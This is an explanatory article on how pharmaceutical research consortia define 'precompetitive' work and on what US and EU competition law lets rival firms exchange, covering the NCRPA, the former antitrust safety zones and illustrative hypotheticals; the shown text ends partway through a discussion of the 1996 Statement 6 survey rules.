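# How drug research consortia set and enforced the limits of precompetitive collaboration

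## Drug research consortia and why they need a boundary

Precompetitive collaboration is research that rival companies do together on the understanding that the results will help all of them and give none an advantage. Drug companies took it up in earnest in the late 1990s. While still keeping their molecules secret from one another, they began to pay jointly for maps of human genetic variation, and later for studies of side effects and common ways of running clinical trials. They mostly do this through consortia, which are standing bodies with written rules. Government agencies, universities and charities often take part.

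The idea came from electronics. US computer and chip makers formed joint research bodies in the 1980s, and one of them, Sematech, let a member patent an invention made there only if every other member could use it free of charge. The drug industry adopted both the model and the word "precompetitive", but in *Pre-Competition*, Contreras and Vertinsky (2016) found no US antitrust statute, agency guidance or court decision that recognises or defines the term. Contreras had been legal counsel to two of the consortia described below. Since the law doesn't define the boundary, each consortium has to decide what members may share and what they must keep back.

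### What a rival would learn at each stage

Work on a new drug usually starts with a target, most often a protein in the body that plays a part in a disease and that a drug might block or boost. Much of the biology of targets is published, but a company keeps private which target it has picked and the experiments that persuaded it. A rival who saw that information could start a programme on the same target without paying to find it.

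Chemists then screen large collections of molecules for ones that act on the target, and alter the promising ones. Until the company has filed for a patent, the structure of its best molecule is about the most valuable thing it owns, because a rival who learned it could make the molecule or a close relative and file first. The discarded molecules are also valuable because they show which chemistry doesn't work.

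Laboratory and animal tests come next. They answer basic questions about safety, according to the US Food and Drug Administration's overview *The Drug Development Process*. If a company shared that its compound had damaged the livers of rats, a rival with a similar molecule would know to look for the same damage or drop the molecule, without paying for the tests that found it. The rival would also learn that the company was probably behind schedule.

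Trials in people follow in three phases. FDA's *Step 3*, a guide to clinical research, gives the usual size of each phase and the share of drugs that get through it. Before the trials begin, the company must send the agency its animal results, manufacturing details, trial plans and any earlier human data, which together would give a rival nearly everything it needed.

Phase 1 takes several months and tests how much of the drug the body tolerates in 20 to 100 people, often healthy volunteers. About 70% of drugs move on to Phase 2. A rival could use the Phase 1 data to identify a workable dose and estimate the year of launch.

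Phase 2 trials test a drug in up to several hundred patients and last up to two years. They are too small to prove a benefit, but they provide the first real hints of one, and only about a third of drugs go on to Phase 3. For a company with its own drug against the same target, these may be the most useful results a competitor has. A failure suggests that the target is wrong and the company should stop spending on it, while a success suggests that the company should move faster.

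Phase 3 tests the drug on 300 to 3,000 patients for one to four years. A rival that knew in advance which patients, dose and outcome the trial would use could design its own trial to make its drug look better. If it also saw early results, it could change its price and launch date before the results were public.

By the time the regulator decides whether to approve the drug, much about it is public. US law requires companies to post summary results for many trials, although Contreras and Vertinsky noted in 2016 that the vast majority of trial data remained private. A rival would still want the manufacturing process, the planned price and the records of individual patients. It could search those records for weaknesses in the drug or for new uses.

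### Why companies share anyway

Most drug candidates fail, and companies often fail separately at the same thing. Multiplying the FDA's survival rates for each phase gives 6 or 7 approvals for every 100 drugs that enter phase 1. The Institute of Medicine's *Extending the Spectrum of Precompetitive Collaboration in Oncology Research*, which summarizes a 2010 workshop, reports figures from John Wagner of Merck. At ten large companies between 1991 and 2000, about 11% of the compounds that reached human trials went on to market, and only 5% in cancer. Drugs had also become much more expensive to develop. By one estimate that Contreras and Vertinsky cite, the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research halved roughly every nine years from 1950 to 2010, a total fall of about a hundredfold.

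If five companies chase the same target and the target is wrong, each company pays to find that out. Speakers at the workshop made the same point about infrastructure. Bryn Williams-Jones of Pfizer complained that companies had built very similar computer systems for handling research data, and thought they should build one properly, in public.

None of this proves that pooling helps, and several of the speakers ran or worked in such collaborations. A serious argument against pooling is that companies working apart will try different molecules and back different hunches, and nobody knows beforehand which is right. Contreras and Vertinsky warn that joint research tends to reduce the number of independent lines of inquiry, and that one of the abandoned lines might have given the best result. So the case for sharing is strongest where the companies would all have done the same work anyway, and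 weakens as the work gets closer to choosing between competing hunches.

Safety is the better argument. Companies withdrew 28 drugs from the US market for safety reasons between 1976 and 2007, in some cases because of reactions that the trials had not fully revealed. The arithmetic explains why trials miss them. Take a reaction that strikes one patient in 10,000. Even if all 3,000 people in a large phase 3 trial receive the drug, the chance of seeing a single case is only about one in four:

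$$1-\left(1-\tfrac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^{3000}\approx 0.26$$

Researchers can't identify the cause of a drug injury from a single case. To collect 50 cases, enough to begin looking for a shared genetic cause, they would need about half a million treated patients. The cases are scattered around the world, doctors misdiagnose them or record them in different ways, and chemically related drugs from several companies may produce the same injury. One company therefore can't find the cause from its own files.

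Regulators have also encouraged companies to collaborate because they want common methods. One such method is the use of biomarkers, which are measurements, such as the level of a protein in the blood, that indicate the state of a disease or the effect of a drug. A company that invents a biomarker gains little until regulators accept it as evidence, and they accept it more readily when data from many companies support it. In 2004 the FDA launched its Critical Path Initiative to get companies to share data and expertise to produce more reliable tests. The agency can now formally "qualify" a method for a stated use in drug development.

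Companies also had a more self-interested motive. In the late 1990s they feared that others would patent basic genetic information and charge for access. By paying to discover the information first and publishing it, they could prevent anyone from owning it and still patent any drugs they later found using it.

### The bodies that recur

Nine organisations come up again and again in the history of the practice.

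- The SNP Consortium began in 1999, when ten large drug companies and the Wellcome Trust, a medical charity, set out to map single-letter differences in human DNA (single nucleotide polymorphisms, or SNPs). Two technology firms joined them, and by 2001 researchers had catalogued 1.4 million of these differences against an original goal of 300,000.
- The Critical Path Institute, or C-Path, is a US nonprofit that grew out of the FDA's initiative in 2005. As Barrett (2023), in *The Precompetitive Space for Drug or Vaccine Development*, describes it, C-Path gets scientists from companies and universities to agree on standards and methods, with FDA staff taking part, and then applies to the agency for qualification.
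- The Biomarkers Consortium, which the Foundation for the National Institutes of Health has run since 2006, tests whether particular biomarkers are reliable enough for use in research and regulation.
- The Innovative Medicines Initiative was a partnership between the European Union and the European drug industry's trade association, launched in 2008. Public money paid universities and small firms, while the large companies contributed staff, data and materials.
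- The International Serious Adverse Events Consortium, or iSAEC, dates from 2007 and looks for genetic variants that put some patients at risk of severe drug reactions. The FDA advised it and collaborated with it without becoming a member.
- The Accelerating Medicines Partnership brought together the US National Institutes of Health, the FDA, ten companies and several disease charities in 2014 to find drug targets for Alzheimer's disease, type 2 diabetes, rheumatoid arthritis and lupus. The government and the companies each put in more than $110 million.
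- The IQ Consortium (in full, the International Consortium for Innovation and Quality in Pharmaceutical Development) is an association of drug and biotechnology companies whose working groups compare scientific methods, for instance in toxicology and manufacturing.
- TransCelerate BioPharma is a nonprofit that ten large companies set up in 2012 to make clinical trials simpler and more uniform.
- The Pistoia Alliance works on data standards and shared research software. Barrett counts more than 200 member companies, among them 18 of the 20 largest drug makers.

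### When contact between rivals breaks the law

In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements "in restraint of trade", which the courts sort into two groups. A few kinds are per se illegal, meaning unlawful without any inquiry into their effects. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law alongside the Justice Department, lists price fixing, bid rigging and the division of markets as per se illegal. Courts judge other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. Joint research is almost always judged this way, and most of it passes. But an agreement made within a research consortium can still be per se illegal. If members used a scientific meeting to agree that one would stay out of diabetes and another out of asthma, they would be dividing a market.

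Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans companies from making agreements or engaging in "concerted practices" whose object or effect is to restrict competition. Its examples include limits on technical development and investment. The article exempts agreements that promote technical or economic progress and give consumers a fair share of the benefit, provided that they contain only indispensable restrictions and don't let the parties eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products concerned.

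Antitrust concerns can arise before there is a product to sell. In 1996, two Swiss drug companies, Ciba-Geigy and Sandoz, planned to merge. Both held important patents on gene therapy, though the FDA had not yet approved any gene therapy. The FTC objected because the two had been racing to invent one, and the merged company, Novartis, agreed to license its patents to a competitor. Lawyers call this kind of rivalry an R&D market.

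Passing information can also be a breach in itself, even without an agreement. Suppose two companies each have a drug for the same disease in phase 2, and a scientist from one mentions over coffee that management will stop its programme in the spring. The other company, which was spending heavily to finish first, can now slow down or plan on a higher price, and patients lose the benefits of that competition. The OECD's *Information Sharing in Competition Policy* (2026) explains that rivals who want to coordinate must reach a common understanding, check that everyone keeps to it and punish anyone who strays, and that knowing each other's conduct makes all of this easier.

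Under EU law, a one-way disclosure or a single meeting can be enough for an infringement, according to the European Union's *Information Sharing in Competition Policy* (2026), a submission to the same OECD meeting. The law presumes that a company which hears a rival's sensitive information and stays in the market will use it. To escape the presumption, the company has to distance itself publicly from the exchange or report it to the authorities, so staying silent in the coffee example would be a mistake.

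The US Justice Department argued along similar lines in February 2026, in a private lawsuit over frozen potato products. McDermott's *DOJ clarifies stance on information-sharing practices with statement of interest* (2026), a law firm's account of the filing, says the department argued that exchanging information can by itself violate the Sherman Act under the rule of reason, and that sharing data is not presumed legal even when the data are old, anonymous and aggregated. The filing is an enforcer's argument to a court, not a ruling. The OECD finds that countries still differ on whether and how to treat an information exchange as an infringement in its own right.

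The kind of information shared matters most. The European Union treats prices, costs, capacity, strategy and plans to enter or leave a market as sensitive, but generally not regulatory matters or technical issues common to the whole industry. The FTC likewise considers highly technical information less likely to cause problems. Most of what consortia do is technical in this sense, but a technical remark can reveal a company's plans. A company that presses for a joint study of an obscure liver toxicity, for example, may be disclosing that its own compound has just caused that toxicity in rats.

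### Lawfulness and secrecy

A boundary therefore has to keep the collaboration lawful and protect each member's secrets. These two aims are easy to confuse because some information, such as an unannounced launch date, is both commercially valuable and legally risky to share. Much information is only one or the other. What a company charges hospitals may be widely known in the industry, but its rivals still should not discuss those prices with it. The structure of a molecule that a firm abandoned ten years ago reveals little about the firm's future conduct, so competition lawyers may not be very concerned about who sees it. The firm's chemists may still object strongly to sharing it if the company's collection includes related molecules.

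A company can consent to sharing its own secrets, but it cannot waive competition law. If it tells its rivals when it will launch a drug, everyone in the room faces legal risk, even though the company shared the information willingly.

For the same reason, a rule that does one job well may do nothing for the other. A confidentiality agreement stops members from passing each other's data to outsiders, but it does not limit what members learn about one another. It can also worsen the members' legal position if they control most of a market and outsiders need the data to compete. Open publication can ease concerns about competition, but it protects no secrets. The SNP Consortium released its map to everyone at once, with no early access for members, which answered the worry that large companies would shut out smaller ones. It had little need for secrecy because it paid academic laboratories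 to produce new data, and the members had little of their own at stake. Publication alone is not enough for projects that need companies to contribute compounds or patient records from their own files.

The people who enforce the boundary tend to be equipped to spot only one kind of violation. iSAEC, for example, involved a lawyer in all its board meetings. A lawyer in that role will stop a conversation about prices, but may not notice when a chemist describes a molecule that nobody has patented yet.

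## Choosing a definition of "precompetitive"

Before the members of a consortium can write rules about precompetitive work, they have to agree on what "precompetitive" means. Contreras and Vertinsky informally surveyed industry publications, government policy papers and conference talks, and found many definitions but no generally accepted one. Nearly all the definitions describe competitors cooperating on something the whole industry can use. They differ in what determines whether a project qualifies, which might be how early the research is, what kind of information the companies exchange, whether they publish the results, who takes part, or whether anyone gains an advantage.

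### What the definitions test

Many people use "precompetitive" to mean early. Wagner, Prince and colleagues (2010), in *The Biomarkers Consortium*, adopted the phrase "competitors sharing early stages of research that benefit all" from a 2004 book about open-source software. The Institute of Medicine's summary of its February 2010 cancer workshop is more exact. It places these collaborations in basic research, preclinical research on drug targets and the early stages of clinical testing. Under that wording, a joint phase 1 trial would qualify, a joint phase 3 trial would not, and phase 2 would be debatable.

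Projects don't always sit at one stage, though. Wagner and colleagues were describing a study of whether adiponectin, a protein in the blood, could predict how people with type 2 diabetes respond to a class of diabetes drugs. Answering that question requires data from patients who have taken the drugs.

Other definitions depend on the kind of information. Janet Woodcock, who directed the FDA's drug evaluation centre, wrote in 2010 that precompetitive research improves the tools and techniques for turning science into treatments, and that it excludes developing a specific product. In 2014 the National Institutes of Health similarly classed basic gene sequence data as precompetitive. A chemist can apply this sort of definition to a single file without knowing much about the project. For example, a method for measuring liver damage is precompetitive, but the structure of a new molecule is not.

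Defining "precompetitive" is difficult because companies often sell what others want to share as a tool. Drug makers treat biomarkers as shared tools, while firms that sell diagnostic tests depend on them for revenue. At a second workshop in July 2010, covered in the Institute of Medicine's *Requisites for Successful Precompetitive Collaboration* (2011), Marcia Eisenberg of the testing company LabCorp counted standard operating procedures, and the formats for taking orders and interpreting results, as part of "the heart of what makes us competitively different". Testing laboratories often use the same technology, so they distinguish themselves by their procedures. Drug companies set up consortia to standardise such procedures and formats.

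Woodcock also expected companies to publish the results and let other scientists scrutinise them. Contreras and Vertinsky think US health agencies probably took this emphasis from the Human Genome Project, whose laboratories had to release their sequence data within 24 hours. The IQ Consortium's definition is looser. In *Precompetitive Collaboration Drives Pharma Industry Innovation*, an article for the consortium's tenth anniversary, Faul (2020) defines precompetitive collaboration as work between drug companies and third parties that produces an "efficiency-enhancing advancement or refinement" and makes it "broadly available to the public". Faul's examples of availability are publication and "commercialization of a new product". If selling a product counts, two partners developing an ordinary drug could claim to be doing precompetitive work, as long as the result made something more efficient.

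Precompetitive research can also be defined by who takes part. Woodcock's article describes it as "science participated in collaboratively by those who ordinarily are commercial competitors". This covers any joint research by rivals, so by itself it excludes almost nothing. Many projects called precompetitive also involve a university or government agency, and Contreras and Vertinsky think this affects how people see them. But academics may mean something different by "precompetitive". Neal Cohen of the University of California, San Francisco told the July workshop that the word has "a very different meaning" in universities, where researchers compete to be listed as first author.

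The definitions closest to the word's literal meaning are based on competitive advantage. The Pistoia Alliance told Macdonald, for *Pre-competitive groups don't compete* (2015), that it dealt with data that are "essential to innovation, but provide little competitive advantage". It now describes its projects as creating value "without yielding competitive advantage for individual organizations", and adds that members need not share competitive data. A 2010 slide by Chris Waller of Pfizer used the phrase "no competitive advantage relative to peers". Outsiders can't easily check whether information meets any of these definitions, because only the company that holds it knows what it is worth.

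People inside the companies can sometimes say clearly whether a collaboration is precompetitive. In December 2009, Merck and AstraZeneca began a phase 1 trial that combined two experimental cancer drugs, one from each company. Pearl Huang, the Merck vice president of oncology who had put the collaboration together, told the February workshop that it was not precompetitive. Huang said that if it worked, it would give the companies "a huge competitive advantage". Under a definition based on the stage of research or on who took part, the trial would have counted as precompetitive.

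### One case, every test

Contreras and Vertinsky use a hypothetical project to show how much these definitions differ. Three biotechnology firms account for 75% of what the industry spends on developing a biologic drug (one made from living cells or their products) for a rare and deadly lung cancer. Regulators have not approved any drug for this cancer. Each firm's earlier candidates failed in patient trials because they didn't work well enough. Each now has new candidates in early research but no trials under way. The three agree to share all the data from their failed trials with one another, exchange samples, and run joint studies to identify the most promising approach. They will keep the results to themselves and exclude two smaller firms working on the same cancer.

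If "precompetitive" means early-stage, the project seems to qualify, because all its current work is early. But the firms exchange data from trials in patients, and a company usually learns in phase 2 or phase 3 that a drug doesn't work. The project would not qualify if judged by the stage of that data.

The kind of information shared suggests that the work is not precompetitive, because the trial data concern particular molecules. A member could fairly reply that the old data come from abandoned molecules, which are no longer products, and that firms learn mostly about the disease from their failure. But this doesn't apply to the joint studies, which are meant to pick the approach that the firms' next drugs will follow. It is hard to call that a tool or a technique.

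On publication, Woodcock's version gives a flat no. The IQ Consortium's version could give a yes, since a drug for this cancer would be a new product and the collaboration would make the search for it cheaper. (Whether three firms working only with each other count as "pharmaceutical companies and third parties" is another question.)

The group's membership doesn't settle whether its work is precompetitive either. The three firms are commercial competitors doing science together, so they fit Woodcock's description. But someone who associates "precompetitive" with public partners or open membership would object that no university or agency takes part and that the other two firms in the field are excluded.

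Whether anyone gains an advantage depends on whom the firms are compared with. All three members receive everything, so in principle none gets ahead of the others, though a firm that contributed ten failures and got two in return might disagree. All three gain an advantage over the two outside firms. "Individual organizations" and "peers" could refer to either group.

Contreras and Vertinsky conclude that the project would probably raise antitrust concerns, and several of their reasons don't appear in any of the definitions. The three firms would pursue fewer lines of research, which is one of the aims of the agreement. The two outsiders might fall too far behind to stay in the field. No separate organisation stands between the joint work and each firm's decisions about its own products. The main benefit is savings for the members, which don't justify an agreement that otherwise harms competition.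 The firms would also be asked whether they could have avoided the duplicated work in a less restrictive way.

### Early work that harms, late work that helps

US antitrust law doesn't recognise the term "precompetitive", but Contreras and Vertinsky complain that drug companies and health agencies act as though the label gave legal protection. Even the SNP Consortium, which adopted an antitrust policy and notified the government of its membership under the NCRPA, relied partly on being "precompetitive" to ease concerns. Contreras and Vertinsky use three more invented cases to argue that this mistake encourages companies to join harmful early-stage projects and discourages them from joining useful late-stage ones.

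In one example, six companies that account for more than 90% of private US research spending on Parkinson's disease, which has no effective treatment, agree to look for biomarkers jointly for ten years. They set up a separate organisation to hold the samples and data, and they release the results to the public free of charge. This is close to a model precompetitive project because it concerns research tools, comes before any product and makes its findings public. But each company would probably cut back its own biomarker research, and outsiders might not be able to fill the gap if the six also hold the key patents. Contreras and Vertinsky think the benefits could still outweigh the harm, particularly if the companies offer to license those patents, but they aren't certain.

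Their influenza case has the opposite outcome. Companies A and B already sell drugs for a new strain of flu and together have 55% of the market. Company C has the only drug approved for children, and has refused to discuss licensing its patents and data. A and B form a joint venture to develop, make and sell another children's drug. They share confidential data, license their flu patents exclusively to the venture, and admit other manufacturers only if both agree. The project looks far from precompetitive, since it is late-stage, secret, closed and aimed at a specific product. Contreras and Vertinsky still expect it to increase competition, because it may give children a second drug. They don't think it unreasonable to exclude companies that didn't invest at the start.

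In the remaining case, which concerns openness, six large companies with 65% of private research spending on Alzheimer's treatments start a collaboration that anyone in the industry can join. They share data from failed trials, as the lung cancer firms do, and what they know about useful biomarkers. In return, every member must share its own results in the field and license any relevant patents to the others for free. Only members see the results, and the arrangement continues until every member votes to end it.

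As a result, more companies might pursue more ideas, which would be good for competition. But a start-up whose only assets are its data and a patent would have to give up exclusive control of both before it could see what the large companies see, so it might stay out of the field. Four of the six founders also sell drugs that ease the symptoms of Alzheimer's, and Contreras and Vertinsky note in their general advice that companies in that position may have reason to delay better drugs.

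These cases are lawyers' hypotheticals, with market shares chosen to make the point. Contreras and Vertinsky acknowledge that US authorities have raised concerns about research competition mostly in mergers and have paid less attention to collaborations. The cases are therefore weak evidence that a real consortium would face legal trouble, but much better evidence that the word "precompetitive" can't replace a legal analysis. The Parkinson's project is still open to challenge even though it has nearly every feature people associate with the word, and the flu venture is probably lawful with almost none of them.

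### Does the label hold sharing back?

A year before that article, Vertinsky (2015) had objected to the term on different grounds in *Patents, Partnerships, and the Pre-Competitive Collaboration Myth in Pharmaceutical Innovation*. Governments use public-private partnerships to get companies to share more, but they aim them at areas the companies consider precompetitive, where companies are already inclined to share. The knowledge that could prevent the most waste, such as which candidates are in testing and why earlier ones failed, is competitive and so is left out of the partnerships.

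The Accelerating Medicines Partnership, one of Vertinsky's examples, was supposed to extend sharing into work that companies had traditionally kept to themselves. After more than two years of intense negotiation, it still concentrated on things like biomarkers, which drug companies had little interest in patenting. Members had to publish a discovery before using it in their own research, and Vertinsky suspects that a company with a lead would therefore have reason to hold back until the agreement ended.

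Vertinsky also argues that the companies draw the line to suit themselves. Partnerships need companies to participate voluntarily, so the companies have a large say in what counts as precompetitive. They gain when their inputs, including biomarkers and research tools, are free, even if a diagnostics firm or a university had hoped to earn money by patenting them. The line can also reinforce itself, because once everyone agrees that a narrow area is for sharing, companies may guard everything outside it more closely.

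Partnerships can produce data that might not otherwise exist, so the claim that they only reach areas where companies would share anyway is too strong. The Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative, another of Vertinsky's examples, follows patients over many years and gives their brain scans and test results to qualified scientists anywhere. No single company wanted to pay for it, but all the major drug companies were happy to take part once the National Institutes of Health had put up two thirds of the original money. The initiative has since provided data to more than 4,000 scientists. Vertinsky's objection applies better to information that companies already have. The initiative distributes data from its own studies, while the companies kept the data from their own trials private.

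Defenders of the term can reply that its vagueness is useful. If nobody has fixed the boundary, companies can move it when their interests change, without asking a legislature or a court. At the July 2010 workshop Aidan Power, a Pfizer vice president, said that a few years earlier the company would have counted the chemistry, execution and quality of its products as competitive. Now, in the words of the Institute of Medicine's summary, "even these areas may not be inviolate". Power expected the shared area to keep growing and in-house research to shrink, partly because Pfizer could no longer afford to patent everything, as it once had.

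Goldman, Compton and Mittleman (2013), in *Public-private partnerships as driving forces in the quest for innovative medicines*, report that companies had already extended the precompetitive area to some late trials. Their main example is the Innovative Medicines Initiative's antibiotics programme, which had a budget of up to €500 million and was to support the last trials before approval of drugs for resistant staphylococcus infections. The boundary can therefore move a long way, but here it did so in a field where, they say, companies needed outside incentives to take any interest. Vertinsky could fairly answer that the companies had little to lose there.

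The boldest attempt to move the boundary was Arch2POCM (Archipelago to Proof of Clinical Mechanism), proposed around 2011. It was meant to stop companies from separately testing drugs against the same wrong target. Researchers from universities and companies would choose untried targets, make a test compound for each, and take it through phase 2, publishing all the data along the way and patenting nothing. If a compound worked, companies could use the published results to design and patent their own drugs, or bid for exclusive rights to the compound's data, which would give them some protection from copies when they sought approval.

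Arch2POCM would have made nearly every experiment up to the end of phase 2 precompetitive by changing the rules for sharing results. It did not claim that sharing this work had been harmless before. A phase 2 result is very valuable to a company whose rivals don't have it, but it gives nobody an advantage if everybody gets it on the same day.

Arch2POCM's model was clever, but it required companies to give up something valuable, and they mostly wouldn't. By 2015, Vertinsky reports, few large drug companies had endorsed the model and it had failed to attract enough private money. Companies preferred to negotiate limited patent arrangements, project by project, in areas they already considered precompetitive. This failure counts against the idea that a vague term will expand by itself, because the definition of "precompetitive" didn't rule out Arch2POCM and too few companies still wanted to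 join.

### What each definition is good for

A research director with many programmes can reasonably use the stage of research to make a quick first list of those that might suit a partnership. Later decisions shouldn't depend on stage, because early projects can include some of a company's most valuable secrets, such as its choice of target.

Everyday rules are most practical when they define "precompetitive" by the kind of information being shared. A scientist about to show a slide needs an answer on the spot, and can tell whether the slide contains a molecule's structure far more easily than whether it confers a competitive advantage. However, the categories have to suit the members. If drug companies wrote the list of what can be shared, it would include much of what a diagnostics firm sells.

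Publication is the easiest condition for outsiders to verify, and it addresses the worry that large companies will shut out small ones. It would have fixed part of the lung cancer agreement. But it does not stop members from dropping their own research, which is the problem in the Parkinson's case, and it is useless for data that companies will never agree to publish.

Looking at who takes part helps a consortium decide whom to invite. An agency or university can watch what the companies do and speak up for the public, but its presence doesn't make a particular exchange of information safe.

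A company deciding whether to join a consortium should ask how joining would affect its competitive advantage, as Huang's answer shows. Managers should consider the company's position relative to both the other members and the firms left outside, and reconsider it as the company's plans change. Competitive advantage makes a poor rule for the consortium as a whole, because members would have to reveal what they are working on to explain why something is sensitive.

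The IQ Consortium's definition suits an article about an association's achievements, but it is of little use for setting limits because it could cover the lung cancer project and most other joint work that ends in a product.

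## Finding out what US and EU competition law lets rivals exchange

Calling research "precompetitive" does not determine whether it is legal, so a consortium's lawyer has to find out what the ordinary rules allow. In the United States, the strongest protection is a statute on joint research. The enforcement agencies used to supplement it with guidelines that gave specific numerical thresholds, but they have withdrawn them. The European Union still sets a numerical threshold for research agreements in a binding regulation.

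### Notifying a consortium under the NCRPA

In the United States, the first law to check is the *National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993* (NCRPA). Congress first passed it in 1984 for joint research and widened it in 1993 to cover joint production. The Act applies to "joint ventures", which it defines broadly. Two or more parties qualify, even without setting up a company, if their purpose is to run experiments, test techniques, or collect, exchange and analyse research information. Most of what drug consortia do easily fits this definition.

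A court has to judge the work of such a venture under the rule of reason and consider its effects on competition, including competition in research and development. It can't treat the work as per se illegal. A consortium gets this protection without filing anything.

Filing limits the damages that a consortium's members may owe. Normally, a private party that wins a US antitrust case recovers three times its loss. If a court found that a consortium had cost a small diagnostics firm $20 million, the members would owe $60 million, or $20 million plus interest if they had notified the government of the venture in time. They would pay the firm's legal costs in either case. The limit also applies to claims that states bring and to claims under state law.

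Filing requires little paperwork. Within 90 days of signing a written agreement, one member notifies the Attorney General and the FTC on behalf of the whole venture, naming the parties and describing the venture's nature and objectives. Within 30 days, one of the agencies is supposed to publish a notice in the Federal Register, the US government's daily journal, listing the parties and describing the planned work in general terms. The agencies keep the rest of the filing confidential. Members see the notice before it appears and can withdraw the filing if they would rather give up the protection than have the notice published.

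When a company joins or leaves, the consortium must report the change within 90 days to keep the limit on damages. The Pistoia Alliance, which works on data standards and research software, does this regularly. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Notice Pursuant to the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993* (2026), Pistoia reported on 20 January 2026 that six members had joined, including the British company Cresset Biomolecular Discovery, and that two had left, including the Belgian company Galapagos. Its previous filing was 81 days earlier. A consortium that reports all its changes at least every 90 days can't miss the deadline, because any unreported change must have happened since its last filing.

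The government has been less punctual, publishing Pistoia's January filing on 26 March, 65 days after receiving it, and taking 48 days to publish the original one in 2009. The delays do not harm the members, because protection under the Act begins after 30 days even if no notice has appeared.

The notice is about a page long. It describes none of Pistoia's projects and includes no judgement on whether they are lawful. Publication doesn't mean the agencies have approved the venture, and neither side in a lawsuit can use their handling of a filing as evidence on whether the venture broke the law. The government and anyone the venture has injured can still sue.

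The limit on damages covers only conduct within the scope of the notification. Suppose a consortium notified the government that it would develop data standards, and its members then began testing one another's compounds. A company injured by the testing could still claim triple damages. The consortium can avoid this by filing an additional disclosure when its work changes, so someone has to compare its projects with the filing from time to time.

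### What the Act leaves out

Congress excluded several activities from the definition of a joint venture, and members who engage in them lose both protections for that conduct. These include exchanging information about costs, sales, profits, prices, marketing, distribution or how members make their own products if it is "not reasonably required" for the venture's purpose.

If consortium members commission a joint animal study, they need to know what the laboratory will charge for it, but not what each member pays for its own animal studies, even if someone suggests comparing those prices to see whether the quote is fair. Limiting what they share is harder for members of a working group on manufacturing methods, because they can hardly discuss the subject without describing their own production. The group should be able to explain why each piece of information exchanged is necessary.

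The exclusions also cover agreements to divide a market and most restrictions on members' other research. A consortium can restrict that research only as far as reasonably required to stop members from misusing confidential information or the joint results. If members promised to close their own Parkinson's disease programmes and leave the disease to the consortium, the Act would probably not protect that promise.

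An excluded exchange may still be legal, but a court would judge it under ordinary antitrust law, could award triple damages, and might not apply the rule of reason.

Congress expressly protected the exchange of research information, and the statute's list of exclusions does not include the structure of a molecule or pipeline plans, such as a decision to drop a drug. But disclosing these can weaken competition in research, which courts must consider under the rule of reason, so the list alone does not show that scientists can safely discuss them. The list was written for industry in general and is a poor guide for a meeting of drug researchers, who are more likely to know their company's plans for a compound than its prices.

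### The safety zones and why large consortia fell outside them

For more than 24 years, lawyers could also consult the *Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors*, which the U.S. Department of Justice and the FTC issued in April 2000. The guidelines included safety zones, conditions under which the agencies would ordinarily not challenge a collaboration.

The general zone covered a collaboration if it and its members together held no more than 20% of each market in which it might affect competition. In the guidelines' example, two companies each have 6% of a market and their joint venture has 3%, so the total is 15% and the zone covers them. A third member with 6% would bring the total to 21%, and the zone would no longer cover any of them.

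When nobody sold the product yet, there were no market shares to measure, so the agencies counted rival research efforts instead. They would not object to a collaboration's effect on innovation if at least three independent research efforts outside it were close substitutes for its own. Each rival needed the specialised assets for the work and a reason to do it. The agencies would also consider each rival's funding, patents, staff and timing, and whether it could bring a result to market.

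Large drug consortia would rarely have met either test. The members of groups as broad as TransCelerate or the Pistoia Alliance are likely to hold more than 20% of combined sales in many disease areas, and exceeding that limit in one affected market was enough to lose the protection. The research test was also difficult because once most of a field has joined a consortium, there may not be three capable rivals left outside it. Contreras and Vertinsky's hypothetical lung cancer agreement would have failed this test because only two other firms were working on the disease. A consortium developing a general tool, such as a toxicity test, had a better chance if universities or testing companies were doing similar work.

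An agreement that is lawful when a consortium forms could also become unlawful as the consortium grows. The guidelines describe 25 banks that set up a network of cash machines and agree not to join any other network. Ten years later, the network has 900 banks and 60% of the machines in one area, and fees have risen sharply. The agencies would judge the exclusivity rule by its effects at that point, when far fewer rival networks remain. Consortia with open membership, such as Pistoia, have the same reason to repeat their legal analysis as they grow.

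The agencies did not presume that collaborations outside the zones were harmful. The influenza venture from the previous section, whose parents had 55% of the market, would have been far over the limit even though it would probably have increased competition. In such cases the agencies looked at the details, and this part of the guidelines is still a useful account of how American enforcers reason.

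Regulators worried more about information on prices, output, costs and strategy than about other subjects. They were more concerned about current and future plans than about past information, and more concerned about one company's figures than about totals that hid who had supplied what. They also gave credit for safeguards, such as keeping marketing staff out of a research collaboration or having an independent third party handle sensitive data.

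In one of the agencies' examples, two small software companies sell through a joint distributor, which collects comments from customers. Each company receives the comments on its own product, and both receive the general comments about such software at the same time. The companies set their prices separately and follow the rules against disclosure, and the agencies would not investigate further. A drug consortium could use a similar arrangement, with its laboratory returning each member's results to that member alone and giving everyone the combined findings.

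The guidelines also identified conditions that make joint research riskier for competition, and two of them are common in the drug industry. Companies that already earn a lot from a product may want to slow down research that would replace it. And when a product needs regulatory approval, companies that start late may be unable to catch up with those that cut back their research. The agencies were somewhat less concerned because research is secret, which makes it hard for companies to check whether rivals are keeping to an agreement to slow down. But a consortium removes that obstacle if its members report on their own programmes every quarter.

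Even when a collaboration had real benefits, the companies had to show that they could not get them in a practical and much less restrictive way. The agencies credited benefits such as cheaper, better or earlier products, but rejected any argument that competition itself was unreasonable. A safety consortium can argue that pooling cases will reveal the cause of a liver injury and lead to better drugs, but not that its members agreed to slow down because racing makes companies careless.

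The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), in which antitrust experts discuss safety cooperation among AI companies, includes a strict version of this view. One expert suggested that the Supreme Court's decision in *National Society of Professional Engineers* arguably prevents the agencies from weighing other benefits against harm to competition. On that reading, a drug consortium's concern for patients would help its case only if the consortium also improved the products patients could buy.

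### Five contributors and a 25% limit

In 1996 the Justice Department and the FTC issued policy statements on health care, including Statement 6, which dealt with surveys in which hospitals and doctors compared prices and wages. Lawyers also turned to Statement 6 when companies outside health care wanted to compare prices or costs. A former enforcer quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) said that lawyers in many industries had relied on it for nearly three decades.

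Under Statement 6, the agencies would ordinarily not challenge a survey if a third party managed it and the data were more than three months old. Each published statistic also had to use data from at least five contributors, with none accounting for more than 25% of it by weight. The figures had to be combined so that readers could not work out what any one contributor charged or paid.

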